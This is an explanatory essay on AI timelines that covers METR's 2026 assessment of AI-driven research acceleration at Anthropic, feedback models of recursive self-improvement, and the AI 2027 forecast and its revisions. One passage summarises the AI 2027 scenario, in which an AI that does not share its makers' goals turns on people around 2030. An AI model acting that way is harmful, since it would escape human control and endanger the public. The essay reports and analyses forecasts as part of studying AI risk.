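Ege Erdil, a former Epoch AI researcher who co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work, argued in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025) that AI lacks several abilities most jobs need, such as staying coherent over a long project. He argued that developers will need enormous increases in compute to give it those abilities, and he expected full automation of remote work to take around 20 years.

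He also suggests extrapolating AI revenue, since AI that could replace most workers should earn revenue comparable to their wages. The world's wages come to very roughly $60 trillion a year, almost 900 times Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026. If that revenue tripled every year, it would reach $60 trillion in about six years. At Anthropic's third-quarter pace of 4.7x a year, it would take a little over four. Growth will almost certainly slow well before then, so neither figure is a forecast. But the extrapolation now gives dates on either side of December 2031, so it no longer supports expecting a wait of 20 years.

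### Laboratories before the economy

AI could also transform research at a few AI companies before most other employers have changed much. Their researchers are expert users, work largely on their own code, and don't need a regulator's permission to change how they work. There are also too few of them for a doubling of their output to show up in national statistics. If they used AI to build much more capable AI, users might have to adapt far less to it than to today's tools.

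Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimates that coding agents alone have more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. He starts from Anthropic's report that its staff merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, and assumes that each line is as good and as concise as before. That is a strong assumption, because the developers in Demirer and colleagues' study wrote 17 times as many lines but made only 30% more releases. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and his conclusion. Anthropic's staff also report large gains, but their self-reports have the same weaknesses as those in METR's survey.

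Erdil doesn't expect laboratories to get so far ahead. He and the economist Matthew Barnett have argued that research takes many skills besides reasoning and writing code, so AI that could fully automate research could also do most other office jobs, and would probably already be doing many of them. This is persuasive about full automation, but AI might double the speed of research while people still do part of the work. A laboratory that improves its AI twice as fast could reach full automation years earlier.

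Whether partial automation can double the speed of research depends on how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips for experiments. If research effort and chips combine in the same way as code and review in the formula above, even unlimited AI researchers would speed up a laboratory's progress by only about a quarter until it bought more chips. Economists disagree about the elasticity of substitution between research effort and chips in AI research, and a much higher value would allow a much larger speed-up.

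### Evidence that would change the picture

A small effect on the economy today is compatible with either a large or a small one in 2031. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI adds 0.1% to economic output in 2026. Its contribution in 2031 will be 24% if it triples every year, but less than 0.8% if it grows by half every year. In 2027 the two paths would differ by only 0.15% of output, far too little to detect in national accounts. The difference would be easy to see by 2029, when AI would be adding 2.7% on the fast path and about 0.3% on the slow one.

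Narrower measurements could give an answer sooner. Narayanan and Kapoor's view would be hard to defend if releases and app use began to rise in step with the amount of code, if the share of companies crediting AI with at least 5% of their earnings jumped from 6% to 20% within a year or two, or if hospitals and banks began handing over important decisions as readily as software companies have handed over code review. The strongest evidence against Erdil's view would be a laboratory clearly doubling its rate of progress while ordinary office work changed little, because he expects wide automation to come first.

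The case for fast change would look much weaker if releases were still only 30% higher after several more generations of better models, or if companies that had automated code review had to bring people back because of defects. It would also look weaker if AI wrote nearly all the code at the leading laboratories for a year or two and their models improved no faster. Public data already offer slight evidence of this. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen at a fairly steady rate since 2024, although the amount of code that AI writes has grown enormously. But if each advance is harder to find than the last, AI's help may be the reason progress hasn't slowed, and checking this would require a laboratory's internal records.

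## An outside investigation of AI research at Anthropic

METR saw records of this kind at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, probably mostly because its researchers now use AI. The trends in earlier sections come largely from years when people did nearly all the research, so a forecaster who extends them to 2031 may be assuming a pace that is already out of date.

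### Why AI that does AI research could bring dates forward

Even a one-off speed-up would matter a lot for the five-year claim. Suppose transformative AI is eight years away at the pace of 2024 and 2025, and so would arrive in December 2034. At twice that pace, it would arrive in four years, in December 2030, which is soon enough to support the claim.

Feedback could have a much larger effect. If AI helps researchers build better AI, which then helps them more, progress could keep getting faster, a process called recursive self-improvement. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) notes that in some economic models, automating AI research compresses many years of progress into months. Whether that happens in a simple model depends on one number, usually written *r*.

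Imagine a company where AI does all the research and the stock of chips never changes. Whenever its software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But researchers make the easy discoveries first, so each doubling of efficiency takes more work than the last. The number *r* is how many times efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Each doubling then needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the one before. There are twice as many researchers to do it, so it takes

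2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long.

If *r* is 0.7, each doubling needs 2.7 times as much work as the last, so with twice as many researchers it takes 35% longer. If *r* is 1.4, each doubling needs 1.6 times as much work, so it takes 18% less time. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

| *r* | Months for each of five doublings | Time to a 32-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 12, 16, 22, 29, 39 | 9.9 years |
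| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 5 years |
| 1.4 | 12, 10, 8, 7, 5 | 3.5 years |

With *r* at 1.4, the doublings get shorter so quickly that the model predicts infinitely many of them within 5.6 years. Software can't become infinitely efficient, so *r* must eventually fall below 1. Timelines depend on how much AI improves before then.

Even if *r* is below 1, replacing a few thousand human researchers with far more AI ones could still produce a big initial jump in progress, though later progress would slow down. The model also allows the number of chips to grow over time. Todd points out that better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more computing power, but this loop is slower because it requires building data centres.

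The model's weakest assumption is that research needs only researchers. They also need chips for experiments, which limits how much extra researchers can add. Nobody has a good measurement of *r* for AI research either, partly because staff, chips and software have all grown at the same time, so it is hard to tell what each contributed.

METR initially expected little acceleration. Much like this model, it assumed that discoveries get harder and progress depends on growing compute, so a marked speed-up would probably need an unusually large increase in something else.

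### The access METR had

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October and occupied the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data.

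Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute, records of how much its training methods had improved, headcounts, and counts of the code its teams had written. METR could also see how much Anthropic was spending on running AI agents. METR interviewed about 15 key staff and worked closely with the two people it believes know most about measuring AI's effect on Anthropic's research. Anthropic held back a few items it considered too sensitive and kept some topics out of the interviews.

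This is much better evidence than outsiders usually have. Most of what the public knows about the speed of AI research comes from the companies doing it, and before this assessment METR mostly had to rely on what those companies published.

### Benchmark progress at 1.9 times the earlier rate

Anthropic keeps its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the AECI. It covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to the technical notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Few benchmarks connect the internal results to Epoch AI's public ones, so scores on the two indexes aren't comparable.

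METR looked for acceleration by fitting one straight line to the scores before a chosen date and another to the scores after it, then dividing the second slope by the first. With October 2025 as the dividing date, the ratio was 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), which means Anthropic made about two years of progress at the old rate in one year. In spring, Anthropic had fitted its earlier trend at 13.6 points a year. If that was the old rate, the new one is about 26 points a year.

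The evidence from released models alone is weaker. In spring, Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above Anthropic's earlier trend, about five months ahead of schedule. But Claude Opus 4.7, a smaller advance released afterwards, was only about one point above the trend. Someone could reasonably have concluded that Anthropic had produced one unusually good model without any change in the underlying pace. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, calls this a valid claim given the public data, though he always doubted it.

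The Indian Express reports that METR had data on three unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. Including them makes the newer line steeper and a single lucky model a less likely explanation.

However, the result depends on how METR does the analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices gave ratios from 1.1, which would leave almost nothing to explain, to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the ratio was 1.4. This figure may be lower because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models understated how good they were, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make comparisons between companies misleading.

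The first possibility matters because a low starting rate makes any later rate look fast by comparison. If Anthropic progressed 30% faster before October 2025 than the index recorded, the ratio would fall from 1.9 to about 1.5. METR lists an unusually low growth rate in 2023–2025 among the reasons it may have overestimated the acceleration.

METR estimates overall that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on "well-specified tasks" about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. This range is broader than the interval around 1.9 because it also allows for faults in the index and for conflicting evidence. The estimate is a judgement rather than a calculation, and NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that METR's team had some disagreements about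 it.

The AECI relies on well-specified tasks, a weakness that critics also found in the time-horizon graph. Anthropic's models could be improving twice as fast at these tasks while still improving at the old pace at choosing research directions or running a business. But METR says that the AECI has sometimes understated how much a model's real-world impact grew, so it can err in either direction.

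### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

Doubling the pace of AI research would bring transformative AI sooner whatever the cause, but only some causes would keep increasing the pace. If Anthropic had hired better people, for example, research would speed up once, but the faster research would not feed back into further speedups.

METR says it is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for a majority of it, perhaps about 80%, but stresses how uncertain that figure is. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, with AI's contribution growing since.

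Taken literally, these figures give a rough estimate of how much AI sped up progress. If Anthropic's pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the pace would have been 1.2 without that contribution, so AI multiplied progress by 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7. The same calculation gives about 1.2 if the overall acceleration was 1.3x, and 2.1 if it was 3x. Anthropic already used some AI before October 2025, so the gain over having no AI would be somewhat larger.

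A figure of 1.7 is hard to reconcile with the previous section's formula, which puts the ceiling at about 1.26 when chips are fixed. The formula would allow 1.7 only if chips had a weight of about 20% instead of half, assuming it remained just as difficult to substitute one input for the other. So either research depends less on chips than the equal weights imply, or researchers can get round a shortage, for example by designing experiments that need less computing power, or AI is responsible for less of the speed-up than METR thinks. The material Anthropic removed probably includes evidence that would help decide between these explanations.

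Even with training compute ruled out, a company could be improving faster because it runs more experiments, recruits well or has found a new method. For example, Epoch AI found that three of four public measures of AI ability had accelerated, seemingly because of reasoning models. An outsider who saw only the acceleration might have thought that AI had begun to speed up its own development, when people had found a better way to train it.

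#### Staff estimates

Anthropic's employees report far larger productivity gains than METR estimated. In informal Slack polls in October, users of the company's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. According to The Indian Express, that was double the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considers the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and because one person's productivity isn't the same as the company's pace. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of staff surveys in its May review of an earlier risk report, objecting to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the way Anthropic framed the questions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more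 productive* raised similar doubts about an earlier claim of a 4x productivity gain, asking exactly what the question was and how long people had spent answering it.

But a 12-fold gain for individuals and a twofold gain for the company could both be accurate. Suppose AI makes 55% of research work 12 times faster and doesn't help with the rest. A project that took 100 days would then take about 50, with 45 of them spent on the unaided work. Even if the aided work took no time at all, the project would still take 45 days, a 2.2-fold gain. If Anthropic is in this position, improving AI at the work it already speeds up will add little, and further acceleration depends on AI taking over the other 45%.

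Counts of code raise the same problem. Kwa's estimate that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output started from an eightfold rise in merged code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that figure almost certainly overstates the real gain. Kwa's argument is still stronger than it first looks, because a strict bottleneck would have limited the amount of code too. Someone who splits her time evenly between coding and other work, and needs both in fixed proportion, could at most double her output of code if coding became instant. An eightfold rise therefore rules out such a bottleneck, unless much of the code is nearly worthless.

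One reader of Kwa's argument proposed roughly that. Faster coding lets people test more product ideas, he wrote, but they find good ones about as often as before. Researchers may likewise run many experiments that they wouldn't have bothered with when each took a week to program. The extra experiments have some value, but they are the ones people thought least worth doing.

The best way to find out how much AI helps would be a controlled experiment in which the same researchers work both with and without it. The Decoder reports that METR would find this extremely informative but that it is hard to organise. One reason is that people don't want to give up AI, which is why some programmers wouldn't join METR's second trial. A company competing to build the best model has even less reason to take AI away from its researchers for half their projects.

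### The companies' own measures

Anthropic had published lower figures before METR's assessment. In its August risk report, it said AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic also lowered its confidence in that judgement because its most concrete tests had begun to "saturate" and no longer registered further gains.

METR also read the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one leading indicator in that version. "Not yet by a factor of two" was therefore accurate only in a narrow sense, and METR said that the public report as a whole understated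 the acceleration.

According to Zvi, the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a document that describes the model's abilities and risks, put the speed-up at 1.5x or more. The card for Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7x. The differences between these figures and METR's 1.9x don't show that progress sped up within a few weeks. The Opus figure is only a lower bound, and METR's is higher than the Haiku card's because it included newer, unreleased models. The company's figures and METR's are close, and both indicate that progress has accelerated, but they aren't independent because they partly come from the same index.

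Anthropic reported in September that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, though its own models did the rating. A straight line through those two figures would pass 50% in February 2027 and reach 100% a year later. In Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's data, which Zvi quotes, Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027, and that research is plausibly close to fully automated by the end of the year.

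Extrapolating a share in this way is risky because the last tasks to be automated may be much harder than the first. As with the 45-day remainder, if Claude led 90% of the work but the other 10% still took people as long as before, research could be at most ten times as fast.

In May, Claude succeeded at 76% of Anthropic's hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks, 50 percentage points more than six months before, according to Tom's Hardware. In a recurring test, each new model also tries to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster the following April. The coding-task result is more relevant because critics expect AI to struggle with poorly specified tasks. The speed test is a narrow task with an obvious score, and a 17-fold better result on it doesn't mean that research goes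 17 times faster. Nobody has audited either figure, and Anthropic published them days after filing to go public.

OpenAI is working towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and says it is "making strong progress", The Indian Express reports. According to an iXBT article on OpenAI's internal index, agents complete 46% of short research tasks on their own. Success at tasks that take a few hours is poor evidence that agents can do a researcher's most valuable work, which may be deciding what the team should work on for the next several months.

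### Missing evidence

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR kept the right to publish its main conclusions and to say that Anthropic had removed material and which findings depended on it. METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal for questions this important.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who runs its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules on what safeguards its models need, defended the decision. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement, in which he wrote, "We redacted a lot," and accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He said that the details are commercially sensitive and that publishing what drives the speed-up would help others go faster and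 so increase the risks METR is worried about.

The second reason is plausible. If a particular way of using AI had doubled Anthropic's pace, a description of it would be very valuable to every competitor. But both reasons could equally justify removing evidence that weakened METR's conclusion, and readers can't tell whether the evidence Anthropic removed supported that conclusion or weakened it. Brinsa complains that the public got the conclusion without the evidence. Zvi supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company, which would let someone else check the full report without giving it to competitors.

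Zvi also thinks METR is implying that its unpublished case is stronger than its published one. That may be true, but METR says much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to fit it together. It's safer to assume that the removed material would explain METR's estimate than that it would strengthen it.

Several things make the conclusion more credible than an ordinary company claim. METR's staff didn't expect a large acceleration and changed their minds after seeing the data. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected an acceleration of only 1.15–1.3x this year. Anthropic's public estimate in August was also lower than METR's, so METR wasn't just repeating its host. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and news that its models are improving quickly might appeal to investors, but it might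 equally make them worry about how regulators would respond.

McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, though it was hard to say by how much. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the speed of progress within weeks, including where the company stands against its scaling policy. Based on that policy and her colleagues' report, Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic appears to have crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration". A companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), is more cautious. It agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

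This evidence covers only Anthropic, which may have adopted AI more thoroughly than its rivals or started further behind. METR's finding is compatible with the steady trend on the public Epoch Capabilities Index because the three newest models behind METR's estimate weren't public. Outsiders can test the finding fairly once Anthropic releases models as good as those three, when the public index should climb faster than its usual 14 points a year. If it doesn't, either the acceleration is specific to Anthropic's internal tests or METR has overestimated it.

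### Will the speed-up keep growing?

For now, AI speeds up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people. According to KSL, a Utah news outlet, METR understands that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model. But Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that this could change soon.

The distinction matters a great deal for *r* because, in the simple model, better software supplies more researchers. An assistant that needs a person to set its task and judge the result supplies less than a full researcher. The number of people doesn't double when the software gets twice as good, so the feedback is only partial until AI can do the whole job.

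People who expect the speed-up to grow point out that METR found no strong diminishing returns. METR also saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, chips for experiments or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. Zvi concludes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Some forecasters changed their predicted dates after the assessment.

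METR is much less sure. Its view of the bottlenecks changed several times in 11 weeks as Anthropic supplied more detail, and it isn't confident in its final view, which may well change again. The finding also concerns whether progress can continue, which is a lower bar than whether it can keep accelerating.

The remaining work will probably be harder for AI. The models that failed to design a useful evaluation for METR in November failed at a fairly ordinary part of AI research. METR's finding also only partly answers Naam's objection about AI at work, because METR showed AI doing something valuable inside a company but measured that value on benchmarks. A full answer would be an AI that picks a research question, pursues it for months and gets a result that other researchers build on.

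At a constant 1.3x speed-up, Anthropic would make as much progress between now and December 2031 as it would have made in 6.5 years at its old pace. A constant 2x would give ten years' worth, and a constant 3x would give 15. If the speed-up started at 2x and doubled every year, the total would be 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32, or 62 years' worth. For the five-year claim, the uncertainty in METR's estimate therefore matters less than whether the speed-up compounds, and METR has much better evidence about the size of the speed-up than about compounding.

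A constant 2x is also not guaranteed to last. As discoveries get harder, Anthropic will need more research effort to hold the new pace, and AI will have to keep improving to supply that effort. METR looked for bottlenecks only up to October 2027, and the leading companies may run short of chips in the remaining four years of the window.

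## The AI 2027 forecast and its revisions

METR's assessment left open how far AI's help with research will compound. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, uses a computer model to estimate this. Five days after the assessment came out, the group forecast that AI able to replace a leading company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027. It had moved its dates years later in 2025 and then earlier twice in 2026, so readers have good reason to question how reliable the newest date is.

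### The 2025 scenario

*AI 2027* came out in April 2025. It describes, month by month, how a fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates its programming and then builds superintelligent AI, all within 2027. If the AI doesn't share its makers' goals, it could turn on people as early as 2030. If it does, power ends up with fewer than a hundred technology bosses and US officials, according to *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, the blog of Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario.

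Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the group wrote a scenario because they didn't think there were good ones that tried to play events all the way through. Writing a story also meant committing to details that a probability distribution leaves out, such as how much money the leading company will be making, which anyone can check later.

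The title refers to the year that Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, considered most likely, though many readers took it as a confident prediction. His median was already 2028 when the scenario appeared. The median can be later than the most likely year when a forecast has a long tail of late dates. Suppose someone gives a 5% chance of arrival in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 12% in 2029. The most likely year is 2027, but the cumulative probability doesn't pass 50% until late 2029.

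### From automated coder to superintelligence

The group's dates are for four successive milestones. The first is an automated coder, an AI that a leading company would give up all its human programmers to keep. The second is a superhuman AI researcher, which can also choose experiments and learn from them as well as the company's best people can. The third is "top-expert-dominating AI", or TED-AI, which matches top human experts at virtually all mental work and could automate 95% of the remote jobs in the US. The last is superintelligence, which must be twice as far above the best humans as they are above the median professional.

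The first milestone in the 2025 scenario, the "superhuman coder", was harder to reach than an automated coder. It had to match a company with 30 copies of each of its programmers, all as good as its best one and working 30 times faster. A forecast date for a superhuman coder therefore can't be used as the date for an automated coder.

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes the current model, which first extends METR's time-horizon trend to the task length that the forecasters think an automated coder must handle. The model then adjusts the trend downward for slower growth in chips and staff, and upward for AI's own help with research.

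Once AI does all the coding, a company's progress depends mainly on how many experiments its chips can run and how well it picks and interprets them. The group calls this skill "research taste", and the model estimates how long AI will take to match the best human at it.

After that, the forecast depends almost entirely on whether each doubling of research speed takes less time than the one before. In the simple feedback model, the number *r* determined this. *AI 2027* used values of 1.56 and 2.77 for *r*, so each doubling took between 64% and 78% as long as the last. In the newer model's median case, improvements in taste alone make each doubling take 20% longer than the last, so the feedback fades unless the company adds chips or coding also improves. The doublings speed up in 38% of the simulations.

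### How the assumptions move the date

The timeline model behind *AI 2027* started from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes in 2025, with a doubling time of 4.5 months. The forecasters disagreed about the horizon a superhuman coder would need, with Nikola Jurkovic estimating a month and a half of work and Lifland ten years. They also divided their probability between an ordinary exponential curve and a "superexponential" one, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The table shows how long each combination takes to reach the required horizon, without accounting for AI speeding up research.

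| Required horizon | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (250 hours) | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years (20,000 hours) | 73 months | 37 months |

Lifland's requirement is much higher than Jurkovic's, which delays the forecast date by more than two years on the exponential curve and by eight months on the faster one. Switching from the exponential to the faster curve brings Lifland's date forward by three years, more than adopting Jurkovic's requirement would.

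The newer model is just as sensitive to its assumptions. Kokotajlo reported in December 2025 that replacing his faster-than-exponential curve with a plain exponential pushed the predicted arrival of the automated coder back five years, to 2034. When he also used the doubling time of about four months seen since 2024, the predicted date was 2030.

The case for the faster, superexponential curve is that AI will presumably one day beat people at coding tasks of any length. Its time horizon would then be infinite, which an exponential never reaches. METR (2026) calls this a good argument, but warns that the model is highly sensitive to how superexponential the growth is, and that there is little data on this. The argument also doesn't establish when growth will become faster than exponential, so the trend could still look exponential until well after 2031.

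### titotal's critique

In mid-2025 a physicist who writes under the name titotal went through the code and published a very long critique. His main target was the superexponential curve. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less, then even infinitely many doublings take only

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months.

So the curve reaches every horizon, however long, by about the start of 2029. The starting horizon hardly affects the timing. Starting from 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, a horizon 60 billion times shorter, delays reaching Lifland's ten-year horizon by only eight months. When a reader of the forecast put 15 nanoseconds into the group's simulation, the most likely arrival date was still in mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

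titotal also objected that the forecasters had treated the 10% as certain, though few numbers in the model mattered more, and had offered little evidence for it. One of their reasons was that going from week-long to year-long tasks might be about twice as easy as going from an hour to a week, since the longer tasks need few new skills. He doubted this, because AI learns from examples and there are far more worked examples of short jobs. Another reason was that companies now release models sooner after training them. He pointed out that this would make progress look faster than it was. If an old model waited seven months for release and a new one waits one, the two are further apart in the laboratory than on the graph.

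The forecasters agreed to drop that second reason. They also apologised for sharing a graph on social media that didn't represent a typical run of the model. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* answered the larger criticism by saying, "We never said that people should trust our model completely," and that the forecasters used other evidence too. Lifland's own forecast supports this, since his median for the superhuman coder was 2030 when the model's versions gave 2027 and 2028. But a reader who saw only the graph could not have known about his adjustment.

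Even some readers sympathetic to the forecast distrusted its superexponential growth curve. *The practical value of flawed models*, a reply that praises titotal's work, mentions that its author had already set the chance of superexponential growth to roughly zero when trying out the code. In July 2025, Lifland moved his median forecast for AGI from 2031 to 2033, citing corrections to the model and METR's trial in which AI slowed programmers down.

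### Later dates in December 2025

The group replaced the model at the end of 2025. With Lifland's median settings, the new version forecast a superhuman coder in December 2031. The old version had forecast one in January 2027 on the superexponential curve and September 2028 on the exponential curve.

The largest share of the five-year difference, about two years, came from revising how much AI would help with research before it could do all the coding. In the old model, if AI doubled the speed of software research, software improved twice as fast forever, because the model didn't account for discoveries getting harder to find. It also overestimated how much early AI would help, partly because of a bug. Three other changes added about a year each: slower expected growth in chips and staff, counting the chips needed for experiments, and updated settings.

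So most of the revision corrected mistakes, and the forecasters said that these improvements had changed their views more than new evidence had. That is uncomfortable for anyone who relied on the earlier dates, because people already knew before December that discoveries get harder.

Press coverage oversimplified the change. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported a delay of about three years. AI Futures Project complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) that journalists had compared its old most likely year with the new model's output, and had mistaken Lifland's settings for Kokotajlo's view. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI, by which the group means TED-AI, moved from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's moved from 2031 to January 2035.

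### Earlier dates in April and August 2026

The dates then started moving the other way. The table follows a single milestone, the automated coder.

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gave four main reasons for the April change. The team had switched to METR's revised task set and added results for three new models. Kokotajlo and Lifland had shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months, respectively. Kokotajlo had also cut the 80% horizon he required from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

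The first three reasons are measurements or interpretations of measurements, while the fourth is an impression. Assuming simple exponential growth, the fourth alone shifts the forecast by about six months, since a factor of three is 1.6 doublings and each doubling takes four months.

By August the group wanted to depend less on time horizons, because nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) introduced a method based on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the group assumed that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo guessed that uplift was 2x, that the excess over 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to 20x. The excess must then rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated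 coder in May 2028.

This method is clearer than the horizon method, but it requires an estimate of today's uplift, and the measurements differ widely. Anthropic's staff reported 4x in an April survey. METR's second trial implied between 1.04x and 1.2x, though METR thinks those figures are too low. Starting from 1.04x, the same calculation gives about 44 months, which means spring 2030.

The third method extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. The agreement is weak evidence, because he chose the settings for each method by judgement. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says that the forecasters may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing. They tried not to look at the results while choosing settings, but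 Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before he set his own uplift figures.

The August update also established that every date from then on is for a world where AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Before then, some of the forecasters had assumed no government intervention, although their documentation implied that they had allowed for it.

### Grading reality against the scenario

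*AI 2027* contains many numbers, so its forecasters can compare its pace with actual progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable quantities moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace in 2025. At that rate, a year of the scenario takes a little over 18 months. The events it places in 2027, including the progression from full coding automation to superintelligence, would then run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in chips and staff moved that period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

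The accuracy of individual predictions varied widely. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, against a forecast of $18 billion. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace the original model implied, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the graph the group originally shared, which contained an error.

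The grade rose to 75% in a July note and to 70–90% in August. Some of that rise may be because the group dropped older predictions from the grading in August, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores. The averaging method also affects the grade. In February, the average was 58–66% when the forecasters grouped predictions into categories, but 75% when they counted each one separately.

Second Thoughts objected that the 65% came mostly from measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction, which don't directly show what AI can do in the real world. AI's speed-up of research was only 17% of the predicted level. A member of the group replied that AI companies' revenue had since exceeded the scenario's prediction. That is fair evidence of AI's usefulness to customers, but it doesn't address the shortfall in research speed-up. Naam adds that the length of OpenAI's real internal research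 tasks that AI could complete with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the scenario predicts.

The scenario's qualitative predictions have also had mixed results. AI 2027 correctly predicted that early agents for ordering food and managing budgets would struggle to find users, and that coding agents would do much better. It also predicted that China would have merged its AI projects and made computing power a national priority by mid-2026, which was wrong as far as the group can tell.

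### From METR's finding to 2027

In November, Lifland and colleagues concluded from METR's estimates for Anthropic that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which matches the rough figure in the previous section. Applying AI's 80% share on a logarithmic scale gives nearly the same answer (2^0.8, or 1.74), while adding 80% to the old pace gives 1.8.

The inputs are much less certain than the arithmetic, since METR gave a wide range for the pace and only guessed at AI's share. If that share were 55%, which is still a majority, a doubled pace would imply only about 1.5x on the logarithmic scale.

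Speeding up progress 1.7x requires making researchers more than 1.7 times as productive, because progress also depends on chips. If progress were proportional to the square root of researchers' output multiplied by computing power, researchers would need to be nearly three times (1.7²) as productive.

The forecasters hadn't expected a speed-up this large by November. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in August, the chance was less than 4%. The speed-up came five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, though it had earlier been among the measures furthest behind. This reversal probably happened partly because AI's contribution rose very fast within months and partly because nobody had been measuring it well.

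The group then estimated when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive, in six ways.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Research taste keeps improving at its recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Workers' own estimates of their speed-up keep growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Anthropic keeps automating its research tasks at the recent rate | Late 2027 |
| Each point on the capabilities index keeps adding more speed-up than the last | July or December 2027 |
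| Tom Davidson's simple model of a software feedback loop | Some time in 2027 |
| The full model, using only simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

Where a row has two dates, which one applies depends on a further assumption. For the last row, the group discarded every simulation in which AI's speed-up in November 2026 differed from METR's estimate. When it also required a speed-up of just 1.2x in May, the date moved later because the remaining simulations had slower growth.

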